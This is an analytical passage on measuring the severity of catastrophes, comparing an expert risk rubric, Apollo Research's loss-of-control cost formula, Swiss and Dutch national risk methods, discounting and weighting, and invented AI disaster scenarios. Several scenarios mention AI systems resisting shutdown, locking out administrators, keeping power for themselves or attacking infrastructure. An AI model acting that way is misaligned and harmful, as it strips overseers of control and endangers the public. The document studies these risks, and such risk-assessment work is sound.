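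The rubric therefore handles capture better than breakdown. It also takes little account of how long harm lasts. It describes a level 1 infrastructure failure as "brief", but its column for democratic norms refers to time only through the word "lock-in". A takeover that voters reverse after eighteen months gets the same 4 as one that lasts twenty years, unless the scorer counts twenty years as lock-in.

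### Unequal anchors

Putting harms in the same row implies that they are about equally bad. Systematic voter suppression shares level 3 with a $1 million loss and an accident that kills one person. The researchers knew this equivalence was doubtful. They ask in the paper how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and leave the question open.

They are most worried about the top row, which pairs authoritarian lock-in with "more than 1 million deaths". They suggest that lock-in might belong nearer to more than 100 million. If so, treating the two entries as equal undervalues preventing a permanent dictatorship by a factor of about 100. But someone who cares only about welfare, and who expects one captured country to be governed mildly, might rate its permanent capture well below a million deaths.

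The numeric columns are also inconsistent with each other. At the top of level 3, $100 million is paired with 99 casualties, or about $1 million per casualty. At the bottom of level 5, $100 billion is paired with 1 million deaths, or $100,000 per death. The Dutch guidelines, by contrast, use €5 million per death at every class boundary.

Level 4 also covers deaths from about 100 to 1 million, a factor of 10,000, while its financial range covers only a factor of 100. A scorer who gives the minister's takeover a 4 is therefore comparing it with anything from a train crash to a war.

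One gap in the scale is that financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion have no level. The researchers first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but when six experts tried out the survey while thinking aloud, they found this was too low, partly because estimates of existing damage already exceed it. The researchers raised the figure to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 at $10 billion. They noticed the gap and accepted it because a sixth level would have made the survey more tiring.

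The property column has the same gap. If the bombed city lost 130,000 homes worth $100,000 each, the $13 billion in damage would be too much for level 4 and far too little for level 5.

The researchers suggest a separate study to agree on a severity scale. The organisers could ask panel members to compare a ten-year takeover of a country of 12 million adults with a disaster that kills a given number of people, and vary that number until each member found the two equally bad. If the median answer were 3,000 deaths, the takeover could go on the same level of the scale as 3,000 deaths. If the answers ranged from zero to 10 million, no single number would represent the panel, and the organisers should publish the range.

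### What the experts' percentages mean

The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers in later rounds after reading one another's reasons. For each risk in their areas of expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points across the five levels to show how bad the harm might be by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional safeguards against AI risks, and once for a future with practical, cost-effective safeguards.

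Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. These are the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average level | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
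| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

With safeguards, the figure for power centralization falls to 11%.

The experts' 18.0% is an estimate for something much broader than AI helping to create a lasting dictatorship by 2030. The definition they saw covers the concentration of power and resources in certain groups, leading to "inequitable distribution of benefits and increased societal inequality". An outcome had to reach the top level in only one column to count as catastrophic, so an expert who thought AI companies would cost everyone else $100 billion could call that catastrophic without expecting any government to fall. The published average doesn't show which column each expert had in mind.

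The experts' written comments suggest that they used the columns quite differently. For disinformation and surveillance, one expert relied on the column for democratic norms, while another gave the lowest two levels 0.1% because of deaths linked to disinformation in Ukraine and Russia. The researchers accept that some experts may have focused on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easier to count.

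One comment on false information compares worldwide losses from scams with "the catastrophic $20B level". That figure presumably comes from dividing the $100 billion threshold over five years. On this reading, millions of small frauds can add up to a catastrophe even if no single event is large and no institution stops working. This may partly explain why so many risks passed 10%.

The baseline was also unclear. An expert on AI systems that work better for some groups than for others asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. The expert gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants. Dozens or hundreds might die each year. But if doctors would otherwise use an expensive blood test that many of these patients' insurance doesn't cover, the formula's net harm could be much smaller.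 The study's two scenarios differ in how much people do about AI risks, but both include AI.

Even with a clear definition, an average can hide disagreement. A panel's average is 18% if everyone says 18%, but also if four-fifths say 5% and the rest say 70%. The researchers report that the experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, and that power centralization was among the more disputed risks. They warn that the averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

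The intervals in the table don't remove this doubt, because they show roughly how much the average could change with a different selection of similar experts, who might all be wrong in the same direction. For false information, the interval extends below 10%, so that risk could easily have been left out of the headline count.

The selection of experts may also have raised the numbers. Some volunteered for the survey, and all graded only the risks they said they knew about. The researchers note that such people may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but one set its threshold at 800 million deaths, so the gap reflects differences in definitions as well as in who was asked.

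Nobody can combine the 18 risks into an overall chance of catastrophe either, because that chance depends on how correlated they are. If each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if they always happened together. The experts did not estimate the overall chance, and the researchers think the catastrophes are probably correlated.

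The average level is the least useful number in the table for scoring severity. Averaging treats the steps between levels as equal, but the step from 4 to 5 can be the difference between a hundred deaths and a million. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both average 3.49, yet the experts thought dangerous capabilities were about five percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe.

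### Apollo's dollar scale

Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) covers only events in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It places these events on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI system from doing more and halting what it has already started.

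This meaning of persistence leaves out recovery. Stix and colleagues compare it to stopping a line of dominoes from falling, and say that standing the fallen ones up again doesn't count. If an AI system corrupted a city's land register overnight and engineers switched the system off in the morning, persistence would be low even if clerks needed ten years to rebuild the register.

To place a scenario on the chart, they estimate its economic cost and convert it into a score:

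score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, roughly the dollar value assigned to human extinction, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points.

Stix and colleagues based their boundary between small failures and serious ones on a 2011 threshold from the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. They adjusted this for inflation to about $1.4 billion. The logarithm of 1.4 billion is 9.15 and that of 550 trillion is 14.74, so the boundary is 100 × 9.15 ÷ 14.74, or about 62. They call anything below it a "deviation", a harm that people can contain fairly easily. Harms above it are classed as "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at great cost, or, at the far end, "strict" loss of control, such as extinction.

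The formula gives these scores for six of their price estimates:

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI steals from financial systems and bribes people | $3 billion | 64 |
| AI email assistant makes people distrust one another | $6.32 billion a year | 66 |
| AI causes long blackouts in the US and Europe | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| AI security system locks out administrators across the US | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
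| Engineered pandemic kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

A logarithmic scale suits harms that vary this much, but differences between scores are easy to misread. Only four points separate the pandemic from extinction, although more than 5 billion people survive the pandemic.

A bigger problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes, so each scenario's persistence score equals its severity score and the second axis adds no information. They acknowledge that persistence and severity can differ, but think the two are close enough for the scenarios on the chart, because a harm usually costs more when it takes longer to stop, as with blackouts and banking crises.

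That is reasonable for blackouts but much less so for institutions. The CrowdStrike update of 2024 was very expensive, yet the company withdrew it within hours, while a quiet takeover can cost very little and last for decades. If the minister's takeover costs his country $500 million, the formula gives it 59 on both axes, which would make it a deviation and supposedly easy to contain. His case is outside the playbook's subject because he controls his AI system, but an AI that kept power for itself at the same cost would get the same score.

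### How the playbook prices trust and services

In two of the scenarios, an estimate of economic cost has to stand in for a measure of institutional damage. In Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's story about the email assistant, people gradually become anxious about writing to each other, and many end up excessively distrustful. Stix and colleagues estimate the cost by assuming that an extra 1% of American adults, or 2.74 million people, develop an anxiety disorder. At $2,305 each in additional medical costs, the total is $6.32 billion a year.

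They call this estimate conservative, and it is, because it leaves out any effect distrust might have on business, juries or elections. It also covers only one year, although the story unfolds over several, so it ignores duration, which should matter most on an axis for persistence. If the same cost continued for twenty years, the total would be $126 billion and the score would rise from 66 to 75.

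The security system that locks out administrators is the closest match to the intact city. It disrupts government, banking, health care and transport, and resists removal. To estimate the cost, Stix and colleagues scaled up the damage from two hurricanes as if each had hit the whole United States equally hard. Hurricane Maria did $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, or 87% of the island's yearly output. The same share of American output is $25.4 trillion. Scaling up Hurricane Sandy's damage gave $1.28 trillion, and they used the average of the two figures.

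Hurricane Maria closed ports and disrupted hospitals, as the AI system does in the scenario, but it also destroyed homes and power lines, which the AI system does not. The estimate therefore uses the cost of physical destruction to estimate the cost of an institutional breakdown. The true cost might be similar, since many months without banking or government would be ruinous, but hurricane damage is weak evidence for it. The two hurricane figures differ by a factor of 20, which is only about nine points on the chart.

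These prices are worth checking before reuse. A footnote gives $30 billion as the lowest cost on the chart, but the appendix lists two scenarios that cost much less. In the blackout calculation, one line misstates $0.82 trillion as $0.82 billion, though the final average uses the correct figure.

### From 40 scenarios to 12

Stix and colleagues started with 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. They kept only scenarios that explained in some detail how the outcome came about and that fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, which left 40. Only 12 of these were "concrete", by which they meant that they could estimate the scenario's economic cost.

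This last filter favours some kinds of harm over others, as Stix and colleagues note. Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction, which is easy to put a figure on because everything is lost. Other scenarios were too uncertain for a single figure to mean much. The report also leaves out human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature, so the chart has no place for a world in which people are alive and well fed but permanently unable to govern themselves.

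Two of the works behind the extinction scenarios are about disempowerment. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI may permanently take away humanity's ability to determine its own future, and that extinction is the most likely way for this to happen. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes extinction as one salient route to disempowerment. Both scenarios are on the chart at $543.5 trillion because they involve extinction. The chart would not show a scenario in which humanity lost its power in the same way but survived.

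Stix and colleagues observe that all 12 scenarios are above the $1.4 billion boundary, and infer that researchers don't use "loss of control" for smaller events. This inference may hold for the extinctions and pandemics that writers like to describe. But another 28 scenarios were never given a dollar value, so the chart can't show how severe they were, and the missing values don't mean they were harmless.

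### The same cases on both scales

Scoring the earlier examples with both methods shows how much the choice of method matters. The dollar scores assume losses of $13 billion in the bombed city, $600 million in the intact city and $500 million in the minister's country. They add $50,000 for each of the 3,000 deaths in the bombed city, using the value per death from the playbook's pandemic estimate.

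| Case | Rubric from the expert study | Apollo's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Bombed city | 4 for deaths; no level for $13 billion in property damage | 69 |
| Intact city | 4 for unpaid pensions; nothing for the courts | 60 |
| Minister's takeover | 4 for democratic norms, or 5 if it counts as lock-in | 59 |

All three cases can score a 4 on the rubric, so it hardly distinguishes them. The formula distinguishes the bombed city from the other two by the cost of its housing. Neither method accounts for the intact city's loss of the offices that would organise its recovery.

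### Bands and written assumptions

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents that have rarely or never happened. They trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core and estimate how likely each sequence is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to general-purpose AI. Assessors trace paths from features of an AI system, such as its capabilities, to harm in society. Where data are scarce, they choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, such as orders of magnitude, rather than exact numbers.

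Bands show how uncertain an estimate is. If an accident has a 1–10% chance of happening and would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is between 10 and 1,000. A single figure of 200 would be easier to use than that hundredfold range, but it would imply knowledge that nobody has.

Scorers can place institutional breakdowns in such bands by measuring functional loss. The intact city's 1.8 million person-years without proper courts would fall in a band from 1 million to 10 million, so the scorer would not have to decide whether repairs will take two years or three.

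Wisakanto and colleagues also want assessors to write down their evidence and assumptions, which is a practical way to deal with unequal anchors. If an assessor notes that she treated a permanent dictatorship as equal to 1 million deaths, a reader who prefers 100 million can change the figure and see how the result changes. The experts in the Delphi study could explain their reasons in comments, but readers can't use those comments to recalculate the averages.

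The framework's workbook then combines the estimates for all the risks into a report card. This is convenient for a company deciding whether to release a model, but it makes the anchors matter more. If the same severity band is not equally bad for different harms, the overall result includes that error and makes it harder to see.

### Scoring incidents that have already happened

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which Mylius leads, grades real events rather than imagined ones. It takes reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from the news, and uses a language model to sort them by type of risk and grade the harm. The model can apply the same instructions to many incidents. Human graders would be slower and their standards might diverge, but a model can misread every report of a certain kind in the same way.

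The news is a reasonable source for crashes, frauds and deepfakes, because victims complain and reporters can check the facts, but it is a poor source for capture. In the minister's country, the first report might appear years after the purge, or never. Early stories about any breakdown will also come out before anyone knows how long it will last, a problem scorers could reduce by grading each incident again after a year. A lack of serious capture incidents in the tracker is only weak evidence that institutions are safe from capture, and it is weakest in countries where reporters are afraid to publish.

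## How to combine harms and recovery time into a score

A scorer may give the minister's takeover a top grade for damage to democracy, a low grade for economic loss and zeros for everything else. How she combines these grades determines whether the takeover counts as a disaster or a minor event. The table compares the takeover with the bombed city and a bad winter storm, using invented grades from 0 to 5.

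| Event | Deaths | Injuries | Disruption | Economy | Institutions | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombed city | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Minister's takeover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Winter storm | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 2 |

The takeover is the worst of the three by its highest grade and the mildest by its average.

### Average or highest grade

According to the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015), officials graded each emergency from 0 to 5 on five dimensions: deaths, illness and injury, social disruption, economic harm, and psychological impact. They then took the mean, so an event with a 5 on one dimension and zeros on the other four would have scored 1. The government's 2026 guide instead lets the most severe consequences drive the impact score.

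An average grade depends on how many categories of harm the designers happened to create. If they split economic loss into property and finance, economic loss counts twice. Averaging can also understate the total harm when the scale is logarithmic. Suppose level 2 stands for 1 unit of harm, level 3 for 10 and level 4 for 100. An event with a 2 and a 4 does 101 units of harm, but its average grade is 3, which stands for 10.

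Using the highest grade as the score keeps milder harms from diluting a severe one, and entering the same harm in two columns can't raise the score. But this method treats an event with one 4 the same as an event with four 4s. A single overstated grade can also raise the score. If a scorer has a 10% chance of wrongly giving a 5 in each of ten columns, and the mistakes are independent, she has about a 65% chance of making at least one. The expert rubric with ten kinds of harm has this weakness, since one column was enough to classify an outcome as catastrophic.

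Guidance for an earlier, internal version of the British assessment says that risks scoring 0 in several impact categories are unlikely to meet the minimum threshold for inclusion (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). If officials still apply this filter, they could drop a quiet takeover from the list before its highest grade matters, because it kills nobody and damages nothing.

### Weighted sums and counts

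A weighted sum lets some dimensions count more than others:

score = w₁ × grade₁ + w₂ × grade₂ + …, with weights that add up to 100%

Suppose institutions get some of the weight and the other four dimensions in the table split the rest equally. The takeover is then the mildest event if institutions get less than about 30%, comes second between 30% and 47%, and is the worst above 47%. If a scorer publishes only the total, readers can't see that the choice of weight decided the order.

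The Dutch analysts' network, ANV, published a national assessment every year until 2014, according to its *Dutch National Risk Assessment 2022* (2023). The early editions used a weighted sum, and the analysts tried several sets of weights to see whether the ranking of the risks changed. ANV's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Geïntegreerde risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2019) covers the impact criteria and likelihood but has no chapter on weighting the criteria against each other, so someone with only those guidelines can check a scenario's grades but can't reproduce a weighted total.

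*Handleiding Regionale Risico-inventarisatie en -analyse* (van den Berg, 2026), which covers the 25 Dutch safety regions, replaces the weighted sum with a count. A risk gets up to 3 points for how many of six vital interests it affects, up to 3 for how many it affects severely, and 1 more if it could set off other failures. For each of the first two scores, a count below two earns 1 point. A takeover that affects only social and political stability therefore gets 2 points, or 3 if it could set off other failures, however severe it is. The method suits floods, which damage many things at once, much better than it suits such takeovers.

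Van den Berg avoids merging different measures by ranking risks separately on actual impact, likelihood, public perception, and how fast or unpredictably they are changing. Users may compare risks within a ranking but not between rankings.

### What Switzerland pays for lost trust

Swiss officials convert every harm into money and add up the amounts. BABS's *Methode zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026), from the country's civil protection office, covers twelve kinds of damage to people, the environment, the economy and society. These are some of the prices:

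| Harm | Price in Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| One death | 7.4 million |
| One life-threatening injury or illness | 500,000 |
| One person without a vital supply, such as drinking water, for one day | 500 |
| One person living with disrupted public order for one day | 500 |
| One square kilometre of damaged ecosystem for one year | 330,000 |
| Loss of trust in the state or its institutions | 27 million to 87 billion, in eight classes |

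The prices roughly represent what society would pay to reduce each harm by one unit. Loss of trust has no unit, so the officials describe eight classes of it and give each one the typical cost of property damage in the same class. The classes range from a few days of doubt about matters of moderate importance to a permanent and severe loss of trust, in which local groups organise public life themselves and may form vigilante forces. The highest class is priced at 87 billion francs, the same as about 11,800 deaths, because the officials matched it to the highest class of property damage, not because they asked people what trust is worth.

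Like other measures of trust, the indicator reflects capture poorly. The minister's takeover could score zero if his citizens never find out and 87 billion if they do and never trust the state again, even though he takes the same power from them in both cases. The top class for recovery time also has no upper limit, so fifty years of lost trust scores no higher than ten.

The score for institutional breakdown depends on the heading under which the scorer records it. BABS values interrupted supplies at 500 francs per person per day, multiplied by 1 for vital services, 0.1 for very important ones and 0.01 for important ones. Criminal prosecution and punishment count as important when a scenario involves them, so their loss is valued at 5 francs per person per day. Civil courts aren't on the standard list. If the intact city's million residents go two years without criminal justice, the loss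 is valued at 3.65 billion francs. If the scorer decides that public order has also broken down for all of them, she adds 365 billion francs.

The bombed city's 3,000 deaths cost 22.2 billion francs, and the cost of disorder in the intact city would pass that on the 45th day, which seems too soon. If each death takes away forty years of life, its price of 7.4 million francs is about 507 francs per day of lost life. At the Swiss prices, a day of disrupted public order is therefore nearly as bad as a day of lost life. That might be reasonable during street fighting, but probably not over two years in which most people still go to work and see their friends.

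Still, critics can make this complaint only because BABS publishes its prices. An average of grades also weighs harms against each other, but the reader has to work out the rates. BABS warns that its prices reflect social preferences, can strongly influence the total and need regular review. It also admits that the factors of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 have no scientific basis. It publishes the class for each of the twelve harms alongside the total, so a reader who rejects the price of trust can take trust out of the total.

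### A profile with thresholds

A scorer can also set a separate threshold on each dimension of harm, without combining them, and count an event as catastrophic if it crosses any threshold. The American state laws work roughly like this for casualties and property. A legislator could add a third threshold, such as 100,000 people losing the ability to enforce a judgment for a year. She would not need to decide how many deaths that is worth, although her choice of number would still imply an answer.

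Thresholds miss events that do substantial damage in every category but fall just short of each limit. With limits of 50 deaths and $1 billion in property damage, an accident that kills 49 people and destroys $990 million of property would cross neither, while one that kills 51 and destroys nothing would cross the first. Counting two near misses as one crossing would fix this case, though it brings back some of the weighting that the profile was meant to avoid.

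The profile may not be enough for a planner who has to choose between protecting hospitals and protecting courts. If nobody combines the columns on paper, she will combine them in her head, and other people can't check how she did it. She is better off with both the profile and one or two totals with stated weights than with either alone.

### Adding up loss over time

The simple formula for functional loss assumes that the function stays equally bad and then returns all at once. If it returns gradually, the scorer has to add up the loss over time:

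functional loss = N × ∫ [1 − Q(t)] dt, from the start of the event until recovery

Here N is the number of people affected, and Q(t) is the level of function at time t as a share of its baseline. When function is at half its baseline, Q is 0.5.

The idea of combining harms and recovery time comes from earthquake engineering. In 2003, Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed measuring a community's loss of resilience after an earthquake as the area between full function and its remaining function on a graph over time. Researchers often call this area the "resilience triangle" because function drops suddenly and then rises along a slope. Engineers can reduce the area by making the drop smaller or the recovery faster.

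If the intact city's courts lose 90% of their capacity and recover at a steady pace over two years, the functional loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 0.9 × 1,000,000 × 2, or 900,000 person-years. That is half the 1.8 million that would result if the courts stayed at their worst for the whole two years.

The integral is still the same for a 90% loss lasting two years as for a 10% loss lasting eighteen. A scorer who thinks deep losses are disproportionately bad can square the share lost before adding up the years. The deep loss then scores 0.9² × 2, or 1.62, which is nine times the shallow loss's 0.1² × 18, or 0.18. The choice of exponent is a value judgement, so she should publish the scores with and without squaring.

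### Harm that may never end

The integral needs an end date, and nobody knows one for the minister's rule. Instead of guessing a date, the scorer can estimate the chance that his rule ends in any given year. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Call the share of the function lost d, and assume it stays constant for all N people. The loss ends at a yearly rate h. The chance that it is still going on after t years is e^(−h × t).
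2. Call the discount rate r. This is how fast the scorer reduces the weight of future harm. Harm t years away counts e^(−r × t) as much as harm today.
3. The expected, discounted loss at time t is therefore d × N × e^(−(h + r) × t).
4. Adding this up over all future time gives d × N ÷ (h + r).

The minister has completely removed the public's ability to vote him out, so d is 1 and N is 12 million adults. The table gives the loss in millions of person-years.

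| Chance that his rule ends, per year (h) | r = 3.5% | r = 1.5% | r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89 | 104 | 119 |
| 1% | 267 | 480 | 1,091 |
| 0.1% | 333 | 750 | 6,000 |
| 0 | 343 | 800 | 12,000 |

If the regime is fragile, the discount rate matters little, because the harm will probably end before discounting has much effect. As h approaches zero, the formula approaches d × N ÷ r, so the score depends heavily on the scorer's choice of r. From the first column to the last, the loss rises by about a third in the top row and 35-fold in the bottom row. If r is also zero, any permanent takeover has an infinite score, even the takeover of a single village.

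The UK Treasury has long used an annual discount rate of 3.5% to judge public spending. About 2 points of that are there because people are expected to be richer in future and so value an extra pound less. The ability to remove a government doesn't become less valuable as people get richer, and leaving out those 2 points gives a rate of 1.5%. Part of that 1.5% reflects impatience. In 1928 the philosopher Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments for that reason, and those who agree with him will want a rate close to zero.

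A better reason to keep the score finite comes from the baseline, because a democracy that escaped the minister might later have fallen to somebody else. If it had a yearly chance b of being lost permanently anyway, the formula becomes d × N ÷ (h + b + r). With b at 0.5% and both h and r at zero, the takeover's score is 2.4 billion person-years. The Treasury's rate already includes about one percentage point for the chance that some disaster wipes out a policy's benefits, so a scorer who adds b should remove any part of that point that covers the same danger.

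She should also average the losses under different values of h, not the values themselves. Suppose she thinks the regime is equally likely to be fragile, with a 20% chance of ending each year, or entrenched, with a 1% chance. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the losses are 56 million and 480 million person-years, so the expected loss is 268 million, mostly from the entrenched regime. If she instead puts the average rate of 10.5% into the formula, she gets only 100 million, because the average rate gives too little weight to the entrenched regime's losses.

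A 1% chance of losing power each year is also very different from Greaves's example of a dictatorship with a 1% chance of ever losing power. At 1% a year, only about 37% of such regimes would survive a century, whereas 99% of the regimes in her example would never end.

### Slower repairs

Broken institutions can make physical damage last longer. Suppose an earthquake does 100 units of damage to housing, and builders repair 20% of whatever remains each year. The damage left at the start of each year is 100, then 80, then 64, and so on, which adds up to:

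100 ÷ 0.20 = 500 unit-years

If the courts can't enforce building contracts and the council can't raise money, builders might repair only 5% a year. The same houses then accumulate 100 ÷ 0.05, or 2,000 unit-years, which is four times as many even though the earthquake did no more damage. The 5% is only an illustration. The Italian earthquakes and the other evidence on recovery suggest that weak institutions can slow repair, but they give no reliable factor for how much.

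Damage depends on both how much is destroyed and how quickly it is repaired. A weighted sum of separate grades for housing and institutions doesn't capture this, because a failed city council adds the same number of points whether or not the city has anything to rebuild.

If the council starts working again after three years and repairs then speed up to 20%, the total falls to about 710 unit-years. This recovery prevents nearly 1,300 unit-years of housing damage, so some of the money for rebuilding houses might do more good if it were first spent on judges and clerks.

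### Entering slow repairs only once

The extra 1,500 unit-years are easy to count twice. A scorer may enter 2,000 under housing, because that is how long people live in damaged homes, and then mark down the council for failing to rebuild them. To avoid this, she can:

1. Calculate the housing loss with working institutions, which is 500.
2. Calculate it with the damaged institutions, which gives 2,000, and enter that figure under physical destruction.
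3. Note that 1,500 of it comes from slow repair.
4. Under institutions, enter only losses that don't pass through housing, such as unheard court cases or a cancelled election.

She could enter the 1,500 under institutions instead, as long as she then enters only 500 under housing. The choice affects how responsibility is assigned but not the total.

Both national methods have rules for where to count each harm. BABS counts someone who dies of an injury only as a death, and counts a water shortage during a drought under supplies rather than ecosystems. ANV's 2019 guidelines list the land register among the essential information services that a scenario can damage, but count any resulting unrest under other criteria. On ANV's scale for these services, a breakdown that makes the land and population registers unusable for several months is class C if it affects more than a quarter of each, but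 class B if it affects under 2.5%. The loss of one city's records would probably be class B.

Giving extra weight to large disasters can also cause double counting. An older Swiss assessment by BABS multiplied losses by 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100, depending on the size of the event. One reason for such factors is that a very large disaster can overwhelm the people who would organise repairs. If a scorer has already accounted for this with a slower repair rate, also multiplying by 100 would exaggerate the harm. The 2026 BABS edition leaves aversion to large disasters out of its prices and discusses it as something to consider when interpreting the results.

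### Where the weights come from

People find it hard to say what percentage of a severity score democracy should account for, but easier to say which of two outcomes is worse. Joshua Salomon and colleagues used such comparisons in 2012 to estimate how bad different illnesses and injuries are. They described pairs of people to about 30,000 respondents, in five countries and online, and asked which person in each pair was healthier. The answers were broadly similar across very different countries. Comparing illnesses with each other doesn't show how bad they are relative to death, so some respondents also chose between programmes that prevented deaths and programmes that prevented illness.

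Suppose a panel makes the comparison proposed for the expert rubric, between a ten-year takeover and disasters of different sizes, with these results:

| Deaths in the disaster | Panel members who think the takeover is worse |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 15% |

The panel would split evenly somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, at about 4,600 if we interpolate linearly on a logarithmic scale. The table also shows how much people disagree, since 10% think the takeover is less bad than 100 deaths.

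Questions used to set the weights have to describe definite outcomes. "Are deaths more important than democracy?" has no useful answer, because one death is less bad than a lasting dictatorship but a million deaths may be worse. Each column's weight also depends on the range the column covers. If designers raise the top of the deaths column from 10,000 to a million and leave the other columns alone, they need to increase the weight on deaths, or each death will count for less.

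Many organisations use the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants rate how many times more important one item is than another. If they rate accountable courts as three times as important as paying pensions on time, and paying pensions on time as twice as important as a working land register, they should rate courts as six times as important as the register. If they answer "two times" instead, their ratings are inconsistent, and the organisers can ask them to reconsider. A known fault of the method is that adding a new option can reverse the order of two existing ones, even though nothing about them has changed.

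If panel members hear from the most outspoken person first, the panel will probably adopt that person's weights. BABS has its experts write down most of their damage estimates before discussing them, then asks those with the lowest and highest figures to explain their reasoning first. The same procedure would work for setting weights.

### Why grids can reverse the order

Many organisations place risks on a grid of likelihood and impact. In "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that such grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Take the British likelihood band of 5–25%, and suppose that one impact grade covers 100 to 1,000 deaths and the next covers 1,000 to 10,000:

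- The first risk has a 24% chance of killing 900 people, an expected 216 deaths.
- The second has a 5.1% chance of killing 1,100 people, an expected 56 deaths.

Both fall in the same likelihood band, but the second gets a higher impact grade, so the grid ranks it as more serious even though its expected death toll is about a quarter of the first's. Cox found that a typical matrix could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He argued that a matrix can be worse than guessing when the more severe events are also less likely, as they often are.

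Cox objects that the grid produces this order because of where the bands happen to end, without anyone having chosen it. This isn't a reason to ignore severe events with low probabilities, and someone who especially wants to avoid large disasters may prefer to deal with the second risk first.

The problem also affects severity scores that leave out likelihood, because many of them use a grid of people affected and duration. In the table that Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid uses for disruption of daily life, 900,000 people unable to work for two days counts as limited harm, while 11,000 people unable to work for eight days counts as moderate harm. The first disruption loses 1.8 million person-days and the second 88,000, so the table gives the higher grade to a loss about a twentieth the size. Eight days without work may well be much harder on a family than two, but then each extra day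 needs an explicit weight.

Defenders of risk matrices add that officials use them mainly to start a discussion. A colour-coded grid is good for that, and bands that rise by a fixed multiple on both axes make some ranking reversals less likely. But if the estimates are available, there is no reason to calculate a final score from the bands.

### Tests that could change the ranking

The 2020 edition of the Swiss method, BABS's *Katastrophen und Notlagen Schweiz 2020*, listed sensitivity analyses in its chapter on interpreting the results. The corresponding chapter in the 2026 edition covers uncertainty and aversion to large disasters but no longer includes sensitivity analyses. This is a pity, because the results depend so much on the prices.

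The simplest test is to change one assumption at a time across its plausible range. A scorer can replace the average with the highest grade, move the discount rate from 3.5% to 0.1%, or halve the speed of repair. She should also change some assumptions together. Someone who expects the minister to rule for longer may also give more weight to accountable government, and the effects of those two changes on the score multiply.

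Finding the value at which the ranking changes is often more useful. Without discounting, a ten-year takeover matched the bombed city's 3,000 deaths if each year under the minister was as bad, per adult, as losing about nine hours of life. A scorer who adds discounting has to apply the same rate to the forty years lost per death and to the years under the minister. If the minister's rule has a 10% chance of ending each year and the discount rate is 3.5%, the yearly loss needed to match the deaths falls to about six hours per adult. If his rule is permanent and the rate is 0.1%, it falls to about five minutes.

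## Three AI scenarios scored in different ways

Three invented scenarios show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of measure. Each is set in a country of 60 million people with a yearly output of $3 trillion, and all numbers are illustrative.

In scenario A, criminals release an AI agent to extort money from power companies, then lose track of it. One January night it attacks the grid. The blackout kills 4,000 people, mostly through cold and failed medical equipment, and causes $150 billion in damage. Most power returns within weeks, but rationing continues, and the country's functions average 5% below baseline for two years.

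In scenario B, a president uses AI to take over the electoral commission, the courts and the statistics office. Thirty people die in protests, and no property is damaged. Investors leave, which reduces output by $30 billion in the first year. The country still pays pensions and has electricity, but it loses 30% of its functions for 15 years.

In scenario C, an AI agent breaks into government databases over a weekend and corrupts the tax, court and benefit records, including the backups. About 2,500 people die because they can't get the money or care they are entitled to, and output is $240 billion lower in the first year. The loss of function starts at 50% and falls evenly to zero over six years as clerks rebuild the records.

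The functional losses are:

- A: 0.05 × 60 million × 2 = 6 million person-years
- B: 0.30 × 60 million × 15 = 270 million person-years
- C: ½ × 0.50 × 60 million × 6 = 90 million person-years

| Measure | A, grid | B, seizure of power | C, records | Worst to mildest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4,000 | 30 | 2,500 | A, C, B |
| First-year money | $150 billion | $30 billion | $240 billion | C, A, B |
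| Functional loss, in person-years | 6 million | 270 million | 90 million | B, C, A |

### Why the three orders differ

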